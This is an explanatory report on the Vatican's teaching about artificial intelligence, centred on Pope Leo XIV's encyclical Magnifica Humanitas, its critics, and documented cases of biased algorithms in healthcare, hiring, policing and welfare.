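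*Antiqua et Nova* is addressed chiefly to parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, though it is meant for a wider readership too. It is a note from two Vatican departments, which ranks well below an encyclical even with a pope's approval.

### Why Leo chose his name

Leo XIV connected his papacy with AI within days of his election. On 10 May 2025, he told the cardinals that Leo XIII, who issued *Rerum Novarum*, had inspired his choice of name, Independent Catholic News reported. He said that the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which pose "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor", as quoted in National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

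The comparison shifted the emphasis toward workers. Francis had discussed jobs, but he built his two main statements on AI around peace and human decision-making. Leo began with the tradition that started from the condition of workers. Little of this shift appears in either Geneva message. In 2025, Parolin listed work among the areas that AI is transforming, but he did not mention it in 2026.

### The commission on AI

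By 2026 several Vatican bodies were working on AI separately. On 3 May 2026 Leo approved a commission to connect them, in an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny, then head of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Czerny's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), the written record of the decision, is dated 12 May. The press office published it on 16 May, nine days before the encyclical.

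The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence has seven member bodies. Four are the dicasteries for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Doctrine of the Faith, Culture and Education, and Communication. The other three are the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The head of each body appoints a representative, and any change to the membership needs the pope's approval. Czerny's dicastery coordinates the work for one year, a term the pope can renew. After that, the pope will assign coordination to one of the member bodies for a year at a time.

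The commission's mandate is modest. The coordinating body helps members collaborate and exchange information about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See. The decree gives the commission no authority to issue teaching or negotiate with governments. Parolin's office, the Secretariat of State, takes part only as an observer, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate are also observers.

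Representatives of all seven bodies met for the first time on 17 June, three weeks before the Geneva summit. They presented their existing work and broadly agreed that the commission should coordinate the Holy See's efforts and serve as a point of reference for others. The dicastery's report, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), lists possible first steps, including a survey of current initiatives, a collection of themes, and guidelines on using AI within the Holy See. The participants also considered dialogue with scientists, universities, businesses and bishops' conferences important. Parolin did not mention the commission when he offered dialogue in Geneva, although this interest would have made it an obvious partner. It had met only once and may not have been ready to talk with outside groups.

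Progress since then has been slow. In December Czerny said the commission was "just starting", as InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reported. It meets about once a month and is preparing a website. Czerny hopes to propose guidelines for dioceses and parishes as well as for the Vatican's offices. He still coordinates the work, although Sister Alessandra Smerilli has succeeded him as head of the dicastery.

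Czerny has been more outspoken in interviews than the mandate suggests. In October he told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that stricter rules for AI were essential, according to Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. He found it remarkable that the heads of the large AI companies had themselves warned of the risks, and could think of almost no precedent except perhaps some nuclear physicists.

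### What changed and what stayed the same

Between 2020 and 2026 the Vatican went from co-signing a voluntary pledge to teaching about AI in an encyclical. This gave its position much more authority among Catholics, but it gave the Vatican no more power over companies or governments, which can ignore either document.

The Vatican widened the intended audience for its statements on AI from a few institutions to governments and eventually to everyone, but technology companies were always part of it. Microsoft's president signed the Rome Call in 2020, and Microsoft was a top-tier sponsor of the 2026 summit where Parolin's message was delivered. The message's friendly tone was closer to that of the Rome Call than to Francis's warning that good intentions are not enough.

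Francis proposed a general treaty on AI in 2023, but his G7 speech and both messages to the Geneva summit omit it. The Vatican's position on weapons, however, hardened at each step. The Rome Call does not mention them, Francis asked for human oversight in 2023 and a ban in 2024, and Leo ruled out entrusting lethal decisions to machines in the encyclical. Neither message to the summit reflects this change.

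The most constant idea in the Vatican's statements on AI is that a human being must make the decision and answer for it. The Rome Call says that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". Francis and the two dicasteries later gave philosophical reasons for this. In 2026, Parolin briefly expressed the same concern when he mentioned "the loss of human agency".

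Parolin's other phrase, the "misuses of algorithms", also has precedents. Francis told the G7 that whether AI does good or harm will depend on its use, but later in the same speech he said that no innovation is neutral. In his peace message he listed discrimination among the results of "misuse", but he also said that algorithms can reproduce the prejudices of the places they come from, which can happen without misuse. Parolin's wording is narrower than Leo's encyclical, but it is consistent with one of the two views that Francis left unreconciled.

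## What does the encyclical say about AI?

*Magnifica Humanitas* has 245 numbered paragraphs and nearly 43,000 words, and much of it is not about AI. The first two chapters cover the history and principles of Catholic social doctrine. Leo turns to technology in chapter three, to truth, work and freedom in chapter four, and to war and diplomacy in chapter five. His account of AI starts at paragraph 97, but the earlier paragraphs give the reasons behind most of it.

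### Technology, power and two ways of building

In paragraph 4, Leo XIV rejects the idea that technology is in itself "a force antagonistic to humanity". He writes that technology has greatly improved how people live, but that each advance has also produced tools that do harm when nobody directs them toward the good. Czerny (2026), in *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, likewise said at the encyclical's presentation that humanity can rightly be proud of AI.

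Leo judges how people design tools as well as how they use them (104), so his position differs from the common view that tools are neutral and only their use matters. For instance, a company that builds a delivery app to minimise delivery times has ranked speed above the drivers' rest before any customer places an order. Just Tech, a publication of the Social Science Research Council in New York, observes that this argument will be familiar to anyone who follows debates on AI ethics, but finds the way Leo places it within Catholic social doctrine less familiar.

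If designers build priorities into technology, it matters who they are. In paragraph 5, Leo writes that states used to guide innovation, but that it is now driven by private, often transnational companies with more resources than many governments. He wants regulation but says the issue is larger than that, and he repeats Francis's question of who holds this power and how they use it.

He also adapts the principle of subsidiarity, which John Paul II had used to defend civil society against overbearing governments. Leo points out that today the highest level is often "not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors". A company that sets the terms on which millions of people work or communicate is therefore open to the same criticism as a government that takes over what families and towns could do for themselves.

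The rest of the introduction draws on two biblical stories. In the first, the people of Babel build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. Leo describes the project as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction" (7). It ends with people unable to understand each other. In the second, Nehemiah returns to a ruined Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile. He inspects the damage in silence, calls the families together, gives each a section of the wall to rebuild and listens to their concerns (8).

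The stories illustrate what Leo would count as a failure, though they aren't evidence about AI. Babel would have gone wrong even if the tower had been sound, because its builders relied only on themselves and left no room for difference. By the same reasoning, a company could build a safe and helpful AI system and still deserve criticism if it had decided by itself what was good for everyone else. Leo makes almost the same point in paragraph 107, where he argues that making AI more moral achieves nothing if only a handful of people choose the morality. The comparison with Nehemiah is weaker in one respect, because his families all wanted the wall, while people today disagree about what AI is for and whether to build some of it at all.

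The encyclical's view of AI rests on the equal dignity of all people. Chapter two bases that dignity on their creation in God's image, so it doesn't depend on what they can do. In his address on 25 May, Leo XIV rejected any view that reduces a person to output, "cognitive performance" or data. On his view, people keep their full worth however much machines outperform them, and a person with a severe disability is worth as much as anyone else. Many people who don't share his theology accept the same conclusion on other grounds, and human rights law also gives everyone equal rights regardless of ability.

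### What he thinks AI is

Leo says in paragraph 97 that he is offering only a few points needed for moral judgement, not a full treatment of AI. In paragraph 98 he says that everyone, "including those who design" these systems, has only a limited understanding of how they work. He adds that the systems' internal representations and computations remain largely unknown, and that this calls for more scientific research as well as moral and spiritual reflection.

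Leo is much more confident in paragraph 99. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", often with greater speed and computing capacity, and that this brings real benefits. In his view, they have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know "from within" what love, work or friendship means. He says they also lack a moral conscience, because they don't judge good and evil or bear responsibility for the consequences. He regards their learning as statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without the growth that people gain from choices, mistakes and forgiveness.

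Leo makes at least two kinds of claim in this paragraph. The first, that a machine does not bear responsibility, is partly about law and morals, and most people can accept it even if they disagree about everything else. The second, that a machine feels nothing, is about its inner life and is much harder to establish. The rules he goes on to propose depend mainly on the first.

In paragraph 100 he then allows that imitated advice, empathy and even friendship can be "engaging and at times genuinely helpful". This is a notable concession after paragraph 99, and some Catholic readers disliked it.

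In this chapter, Leo also challenges transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology. He argues that limits are not simply "an error to be corrected" and that people often flourish through them. Orban (2026), a technologist, replies in *Where the Pope is right about AI, and where Rome risks a second Galileo* that this reasoning has clear limits, and gives the example of parents who would refuse their children modern medicine. The warning is fair, but Leo does not oppose medicine. He has praised engineers whose work could relieve suffering, so he must be objecting to the belief that human limitation is itself a defect. He doesn't settle the hard question of where treatment ends and enhancement begins.

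### Responsibility, transparency and governance

People must answer for what AI systems do because machines can't. Leo's main practical demands in chapter three (94, 105 and 106) are that people define responsibility at every stage of an AI system's life and that society accept slower adoption.

Defined responsibility improves on the loosely shared responsibility in Parolin's 2025 message. If the law specifies in advance that the developer is responsible for the training data and the hospital for deciding to rely on the result, a patient who is harmed knows whom to approach.

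The encyclical's demand for a slower pace strictly concerns adoption. Hospitals, employers and ministries could wait to use AI systems without any laboratory slowing its research. But the encyclical also criticises the race for dominance in which companies and states pursue "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", so Leo would probably welcome slower development too. The case for waiting is that testing, legislation and training take time, and that an institution finds it hard to withdraw a system once it has reorganised its work around it. But waiting also harms people, such as patients whose hospital delays using a diagnostic tool that works. Leo gives no rule for weighing these considerations, and a sensible one would probably depend on how easily people could reverse a mistake.

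### An example: the rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies to manage a warehouse. The employer has bought software that scores applications, and it scores hers low because she spent four years out of work caring for her father, and few of the company's past hires had such a gap. She receives a rejection within minutes, and nobody at the company has read her application.

In Leo's view, people are still responsible when software makes the decision. The vendor has to answer for the data and the design (104), even if the employer chose the cut-off score. The employer has to answer for buying the software and letting it reject applicants without anyone reading their applications, even if it trusted the vendor. This is the kind of complete delegation he worries about in paragraph 102. The government also has some responsibility, because it is in charge of laws and independent oversight (106).

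Under paragraph 164, the applicant must be able to understand and contest the decision, though she isn't owed the job. The most natural reading is that a person at the company must be able to reconsider her application and overrule the software, because a right to contest would mean little if nobody had the authority to change the result.

Beyond this, Leo leaves a good deal open:

- Does someone have to read every application before rejecting it, or only those of people who complain? For an employer with 3,000 applicants, this is the difference between a small cost and a large one.
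- Must the employer tell her that it used software at all? She can hardly contest an automated decision if she thinks a person made it.
- Who has to prove what? She sees only her own result, and would need the results of many other applicants to show that the software treats carers unfairly.
- If she wins, do the vendor and the employer share the cost, and does she get compensation or only a second look?

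The duty to explain leaves the hardest gap. Leo says that people must be able to understand such decisions, but he has also said that not even the designers fully understand how AI systems work. The employer could meet a modest version of the duty by telling her that the break in her employment lowered her score, if that was true. If the software is too complex for anyone to identify the real reason, the employer can't do even that. A government could claim to be following the encyclical whether it banned such software from hiring or required only a one-sentence explanation and an address for complaints.

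### Truth, work and dependence

Chapter four applies these principles to ordinary life. Leo treats truth as a common good that people have to maintain together, and he connects it with democracy. He calls for an "ecology of communication" and an educational alliance in which schools have a central role. In his May address, he warned that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense.

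The proposals on work are more detailed. Abbott (2026), a critic, gives one of the clearest summaries in *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Leo fears that AI and robotics will take skill out of jobs, put workers under automated management and surveillance, and make people adapt to machines. The economy could then divide into a well-paid technical class and a large group of insecure or displaced workers. He wants governments to act before this happens. His proposals include public support for retraining, protection of employment, a say for workers in decisions about production, and company measures that take account of the quality of work. He also wants people who have more to pay more tax.

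According to Abbott, Leo wants justice to shape finance, production and consumption from the start, not only when the state redistributes the wealth they have produced. He extends the idea to data, algorithms, patents and platforms, which he regards as new forms of power, and suggests that society should in some sense govern data as a shared good. This probably rests on the "universal destination of goods" (65–67), the Catholic principle that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, so owners have obligations to others. It is unclear how this would work for data. Unlike a field, data can be used by two people at once, but sharing medical records more widely could harm the people they describe.

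Leo also defends freedom against dependence, commercialisation and social control, and against what he calls new forms of slavery. He raises concerns about the labour and resources AI requires, including the low pay of workers in Africa who label data and the sustainability of large data centres. These parts get less attention than the passages on consciousness, but they follow directly from his account of dignity. A company may build a chatbot that serves its users very well and still underpay the people who prepared its data.

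### Weapons and the meaning of "disarming" AI

Chapter five contains the encyclical's firmest prohibition, against letting machines decide to kill (198), and its call for an international framework on the arms race (200). Both are part of Leo's wider criticism of what he calls the culture of power. He objects to the way war has come to seem normal, to the weakening of multilateral institutions, and to a "supposed political realism". He proposes instead a "healthy realism" that includes diplomacy, dialogue and attention to the victims of war. The encyclical doesn't resolve whether states could agree on such a framework or how often weapons already act without human control.

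When Leo calls for "disarming" AI, he means more than limiting weapons. In his May address he applied the word to domination and exclusion as well as death. Autonomous weapons belong under death, software that unfairly shuts people out of healthcare or work under exclusion, and the race for commercial or geopolitical supremacy under domination. By this definition, the call to disarm also applies to the warehouse employer. The encyclical uses the verb broadly too, in a section on the need to "disarm words".

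He compared the task with nuclear disarmament, which the Church has long worked for. He reasoned that any great technical power can affect people's lives and therefore needs moral judgement and "public control". He also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. The comparison therefore covers peaceful uses of nuclear technology as well as weapons, which fits his view that AI can do a great deal of good.

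The nuclear analogy works well as an argument for public control. Few people would let a private company decide alone where to build a reactor or what to do with the plutonium, and Leo is asking why AI should be different if its effects are comparable. The analogy is much less useful for working out how to control AI. Inspectors can count warheads and measure enriched uranium, but anyone with access to a program can copy it, and the same model may be able to draft a doctor's letter and select a target. States own all the nuclear weapons, while private companies, as Leo says in paragraph 5, drive most AI development. He does not mean that AI should be dismantled the way states dismantle missiles, so control would depend mostly on rules about who may use it and for what.

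Leo also told his audience that disarming isn't enough and that "we must build". He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he was a missionary, and said he learned there that rebuilding means restoring trust and relationships as well as replacing what the water destroyed.

### The presentation and Chris Olah's speech

The presentation took place in the New Synod Hall at the Vatican. According to AsiaNews (2026), Parolin moderated and Leo spoke last. Besides Czerny, the speakers were Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the Vatican's doctrine department; the theologians Anna Rowlands and Leocadie Lushombo; and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

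Parolin (2026), in *Discorso di apertura*, said the encyclical presents AI as an epochal turning point (*svolta epocale*) that raises the question of humanity's future. When he used the phrase again in the Geneva message, he may have been repeating his own speech as much as adapting Leo's. Rowlands (2026), in *Discorso di Anna Rowlands*, emphasized power more. She said a culture of power is reshaping work, family, education and politics, and that the encyclical invites people to turn it into shared power.

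Olah attracted the most attention. He leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) described him as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire. Anthropic published his speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (Olah, 2026).

He began by admitting that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to make money and stay at the forefront of research, geopolitical pressure, and personal pride and ambition. He said that good intentions do not remove these pressures, so the world needs critics who are not subject to them and will tell the laboratories when they are failing.

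He also argued that computer scientists could not settle the matter among themselves. Engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, but AI developers grow their models from a vast body of human writing and do not fully understand the result. He compared the process to bringing a fictional character to life. Programming makes this possible, he said, but the choice of character also belongs to philosophy, religion and society in general.

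Olah asked the Church for help with three subjects. The first was the global poor. AI may displace human labour on a very large scale, and a few wealthy countries control its development, yet no mechanism exists for sharing the gains worldwide. The second was what people and families would need to flourish when AI is everywhere, a question he said no laboratory could answer. The third was the nature of the models. His team keeps finding things in them that he called mysterious and even unsettling, and he said he did not know what they meant. These include evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

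Olah's admission about incentives is the most useful part of his speech, because it supports Leo's argument that private companies should not decide alone and comes from someone with an interest in denying it. But Olah asked for critics and moral voices, not laws. A company can listen to critics without changing what it does, whereas Leo wants binding rules. Leo still thanked him warmly and accepted, in the Church's name, his "invitation to walk together".

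Some Catholics thought the invitation was a mistake. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, an essay in the conservative religious magazine First Things, suggested that Silicon Valley would be delighted to have the pope's embrace along with an encyclical that passes over hard truths. It added that listening and dialogue are far too slow for such a fast-moving industry. The worry about speed is reasonable, but the charge that Leo spared the industry is less so. He criticised its concentration of power, its race for dominance and its treatment of workers, and he said that AI needs disarming while one of the industry's leading figures sat beside him.

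### Objections about machine minds

The passage in paragraph 99 denying that AI has an inner life has been the most disputed, particularly among technologists. Critics object more to Leo's lack of argument than to his conclusion. Santa Clara University's ethics centre acknowledged in its introduction to a recorded discussion of the subject that critics fault him for not engaging with the case that AI models may be or may become conscious.

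In *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (National Catholic Register, 2026), the philosopher Joshua Hochschild agrees with Leo that AI isn't conscious but concedes that Leo left out several arguments he could have given. The Church teaches that God creates each human soul directly, which no manufacturing process could reproduce. A tradition going back to Aristotle holds that a human being is a single whole of body and soul, with a mind that can grasp universal ideas in a way no physical mechanism can. It is also common sense that a thermostat doesn't feel warm. Hochschild thinks that dogma or technical philosophy would have clashed with the encyclical's tone, and he admits that common sense no longer settles the question, because people in the technology industry now differ on what is common sense.

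Leo and Olah disagree less than they seem to. Olah reported states that work in some ways like emotions, but he did not say that the models feel them. Leo could accept those findings and still say that the models only imitate. Hochschild adds that just before his denial, Leo called for deeper research and moral reflection, which is close to what Olah requested.

Still, if the internal workings of these systems are largely unknown (98), it is not obvious how Leo can be so sure of what they lack (99). His certainty makes sense if it comes from his beliefs about souls and bodies, since no discovery about a computer's internal structure would then affect it. Commonweal defends him on roughly these lines, arguing that his distinction between human and artificial intelligence depends on the fragile, finite flesh that people have and machines lack. The Catholic Herald (2026) found it comic that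 commentators such as Matthew Yglesias seemed astonished that a pope is not a materialist.

These replies explain why Leo holds the view, but they won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his premises. A materialist will ask why flesh matters and silicon doesn't, and paragraph 99 contains no answer. But little else in the encyclical depends on the view. If machines turned out to have some kind of experience, human dignity would be just as great, and employers would still have to answer for the software they use. People might then have obligations to machines as well, however, and Leo's treatment doesn't allow for that possibility.

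First Things criticizes the encyclical from the opposite direction. It calls paragraph 99 the chapter's saving grace but says Leo should have gone further and declared it a grave error or a sin to treat AI as more than a mimic of what is human. It calls the next paragraph, which describes imitated empathy as "at times genuinely helpful", incredibly damaging. The essay argues that chatbots have drawn people into emotional dependence, psychosis and suicide, and that Leo has in effect told Catholics that relationships with chatbots are harmless. It quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who warned in Nature that developers deliberately create the illusion of an inner life and said they should remove it.

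However, Leo does not call this harmless. He limits his claim with "at times," and a lonely person might well get good advice from a machine late at night. He also devotes part of chapter four to dependence. The essay's criticism of his emphasis is stronger. A machine that seems to care about its user can do harm whether or not it has feelings, and because Leo is so sure that it has none, he was well placed to say more about products designed to suggest that they do.

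### Superintelligence and the charge of vagueness

Other critics, mostly people concerned with the safety of advanced AI, thought Leo had neglected the largest risks. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says parts of the encyclical read like an AI ethics paper from 2022 because they focus on biased algorithms, water use and control of data. Leo never discusses artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. The article notes that *Antiqua et Nova* had covered both in January 2025, so the Vatican knew about the subject. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document leaves out the danger of a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with humanity's.

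A reader replied in a comment on Transformer's article that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, and that a pope who warned of risks many people find exaggerated might do more harm than good. That was a respectable argument in May, but it has become weaker because AI has advanced quickly since then. A better defence is that much of what Leo asks for would help in any case. People worried about superintelligence also tend to want the independent oversight, slower adoption, international framework and end to the race for dominance that he calls for.

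But this defence doesn't address the critics' main fear, which is a system that nobody controls. Throughout the encyclical Leo asks who holds power over AI and how they use it, and he assumes that somebody holds it. Sharing power more fairly among companies, governments and citizens would not help much if none of them could direct the technology. Leo comes close to this problem in paragraph 98, where he says that even the designers have a limited understanding of these systems, but he draws no conclusion about losing control of them.

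Transformer also finds the proposals too vague and too small. Retraining can help when a factory closes, but not if AI replaces workers across the whole economy, as some companies intend. Leo mentions new taxes and the need to spread wealth internationally but gives no detail, and Olah described the missing global mechanism more clearly than he did. Leo says the Church does "not possess technical answers" and doesn't want to displace experts. That is a good reason to leave tax rates to economists but a weaker reason not to say how large the problem might be, because how much is owed to displaced workers is a moral question as well as a technical one.

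Parts of the document are specific. The ban on machines deciding to kill is a definite moral rule, and the right to contest an automated decision is specific enough for legislators to use. The document is vaguest on the economy, the subject Leo discusses most.

### The economists' objections

*The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, said that people had argued about just war and machine sentience while Leo's political diagnosis and remedies went "almost entirely unchallenged". The claim was mainly about technologists and may be true of them, but economists and lawyers who favour markets had challenged the remedies within weeks.

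Abbott mainly argues that Leo confuses moral ends with economic means. Catholic teaching can establish that the poor deserve concern, but not whether a particular labour law will help them. Automation visibly destroys some jobs, while the lower prices, new businesses and higher wages that follow are slower and harder to notice. AI could give poor families cheap tutoring, translation and legal information. If regulation delays these services, the rich will keep paying people to provide them. Rules that make hiring expensive tend to protect people who already have jobs and make it harder for the young, the disabled and others to get a first chance.

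He also argues that Leo treats government as a neutral guardian of the common good. Officials and politicians have their own interests, and companies often influence the bodies that are supposed to regulate them. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so complicated AI rules might strengthen the companies whose power Leo wants to limit.

This last argument is the best because even someone who shares Leo's goal could object that his method will defeat it. He could reply by making obligations depend on a company's size or on the danger of a particular use, but the encyclical doesn't discuss this. The claim that he trusts governments too much is less fair, since he spends much of chapter five criticising states for making war seem normal and neglecting international institutions. Yet he expects the same states to regulate AI wisely, and he could have said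 more about how citizens might hold them to it.

The economist Benito Arrunada makes a similar case about employment. In paragraph 163, Leo writes that in the age of AI "it is no longer possible to rely solely" on the market's invisible hand. In *Babel Without Jerusalem*, Arrunada (2026) takes this as proof that Leo sees the economy as a matter of moral direction and ignores incentives. He argues that good jobs come from productivity, investment and skills, and that a company facing badly designed obligations will hire less or automate elsewhere.

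Leo's defence rests on the word "solely". He is saying that markets are not enough, and even Abbott acknowledges that Leo sees good in markets when they serve the common good. A contributor to America, who calls the encyclical the most cogent Catholic critique of capitalism he has read, adds that economists' promises of eventual gains are little comfort to people who are poor in the meantime. How much AI will raise wages, and how soon, is an empirical question that neither side can settle from principle. Leo's proposal to give workers a say in how their employers introduce AI withstands the objection fairly well, and better than a general promise to protect existing jobs, because workers often know which tasks a machine could usefully take over.

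For centuries, the Catholic Church trained confessors and spiritual directors to help people reason through particular moral problems. Arrunada also thinks AI could support that work at a time when there are too few priests. Leo never raises this possibility, and Arrunada concludes that Leo says a great deal about Babel and very little about how to rebuild Jerusalem. The story of Nehemiah, who left each family to build its own section of the wall, gives Leo a partial answer. But Leo says little about what the Church should build in its own section, apart from teaching and taking part in the conversation.

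## How good is the evidence for the harms the message names?

Neither Parolin nor Leo XIV cited cases behind the "troubling accounts" of algorithms, but in his May speech Leo named healthcare, employment, security and weapons, which researchers, courts and journalists have examined. There is good evidence that software has treated people unfairly in healthcare, welfare and policing. The evidence is weaker for the hiring software that employers use, and weakest for weapons that nobody can control.

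Leo claims that algorithms can block access to something people need, and that they do so because prejudice has tainted their data. A case can support one part of this claim without the other. For example, an insurer whose program cuts off everybody's nursing care too early is blocking access to healthcare, but not because of prejudice.

### Healthcare

The best evidence for both parts together concerns a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined the scores it gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the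 same score.

The designers had trained the program to predict each patient's cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the program treated their lower costs as a sign of better health. The researchers calculated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

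The paper did not name the program's maker, which newspapers identified as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, which few manufacturers do when faced with an allegation of algorithmic bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that reduced the bias by 84%. It said that hospitals should use the score alongside a doctor's knowledge of the patient. The study is several years old and concerns extra help rather than treatment itself.

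UnitedHealth is also the defendant in the best-known lawsuit over algorithmic denial of coverage, but much less has been proven in that case. The families of two elderly men who had died sued in Minnesota in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with millions of earlier ones to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the insurer stopped paying for nursing care when the estimated period ended, even when doctors disagreed. The news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the program only helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

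In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, without deciding whether UnitedHealth was liable. In both, the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff would make the decisions.

The plaintiffs' allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, often repeated in news reports, deserves little weight. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other denials may have been sounder. High reversal rates are also normal among private Medicare insurers. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these insurers overturned about 82% of appealed denials in 2023, whether or not software was involved.

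A Senate subcommittee published more useful figures in October 2024. It reported that UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices. The timing fits the families' account, but the company could have become stricter for reasons unrelated to its software.

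### Employment

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

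That group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. The company denies discriminating and says its customers control their own hiring. It also correctly called the May ruling preliminary. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that AI or discrimination was involved, because an employer can automatically reject everyone without a required licence. To prove his case, Mobley would need results for many applicants with similar qualifications.

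Researchers can run that comparison on models they control. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did so in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They put names associated with different groups on more than 500 real CVs and had three language models match them to more than 500 job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%. These are shares of statistical tests, so they don't mean that white applicants would get 85% of jobs. The study used openly available models rather than employers' finished products, which might add safeguards or further faults.

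New York City should have better evidence, because since July 2023 it has required employers to commission and publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a breach. The city's own checks have not been thorough either. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 possible problems among the same companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often hiring software discriminates in practice, and the lack of evidence doesn't show that the software is fair.

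### Security

Leo did not explain what he meant by access to "security". It could mean police protection or social security, and failures in both are well documented.

British police forces search a national database of custody photographs with facial recognition software. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software, and the government published the results in December 2025. At one of the lower settings, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%.

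The Home Office replied that trained staff check every match and that it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in tests. But the Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match in 2024 because of the bias, then lowered it after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The laboratory measured wrong matches, not wrongful arrests, so its results establish that the tool is biased but not that it has harmed individuals. Wrongful arrests have happened elsewhere. In 2020, Detroit police held Robert Williams, a Black man, for about 30 hours after a false match, and the city later paid him $300,000.

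The worst known case in welfare comes from the Netherlands, where the tax office used a program to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check for fraud. For years the program counted lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded that parents who had made small mistakes or none repay the full benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data. Neither the discrimination nor the harm is in dispute now. But the program only chose whom to check. Harsh rules and suspicious officials ruined families, so better software would have spread the suffering more evenly but not prevented it.

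Amsterdam later tried to build a fair version of such a program for its own welfare applications. It consulted experts, removed sensitive data and adjusted the model when tests showed that it wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migrant background. According to a June 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often when the city tried it on real applications. The city abandoned the project. This supports Leo's argument that design matters as well as use, because officials who set out to build a fair system still could not remove the bias.

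### Does a human in charge really decide?

UnitedHealth, Workday and the Home Office all give their critics much the same answer, that a person makes the final decision. This is a good answer only if that person is willing and able to overrule the software. People tend to defer to a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray had a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was always right in the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers deliberately made it wrong in 12 of the next 40.

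| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All of these radiologists had the X-ray in front of them and full authority to reject the suggestion. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was deliberately wrong. The sample was small. Radiologists may also take less care when they know a case is an experiment than they would with a real patient, but the drop in accuracy is too large for carelessness alone to explain.

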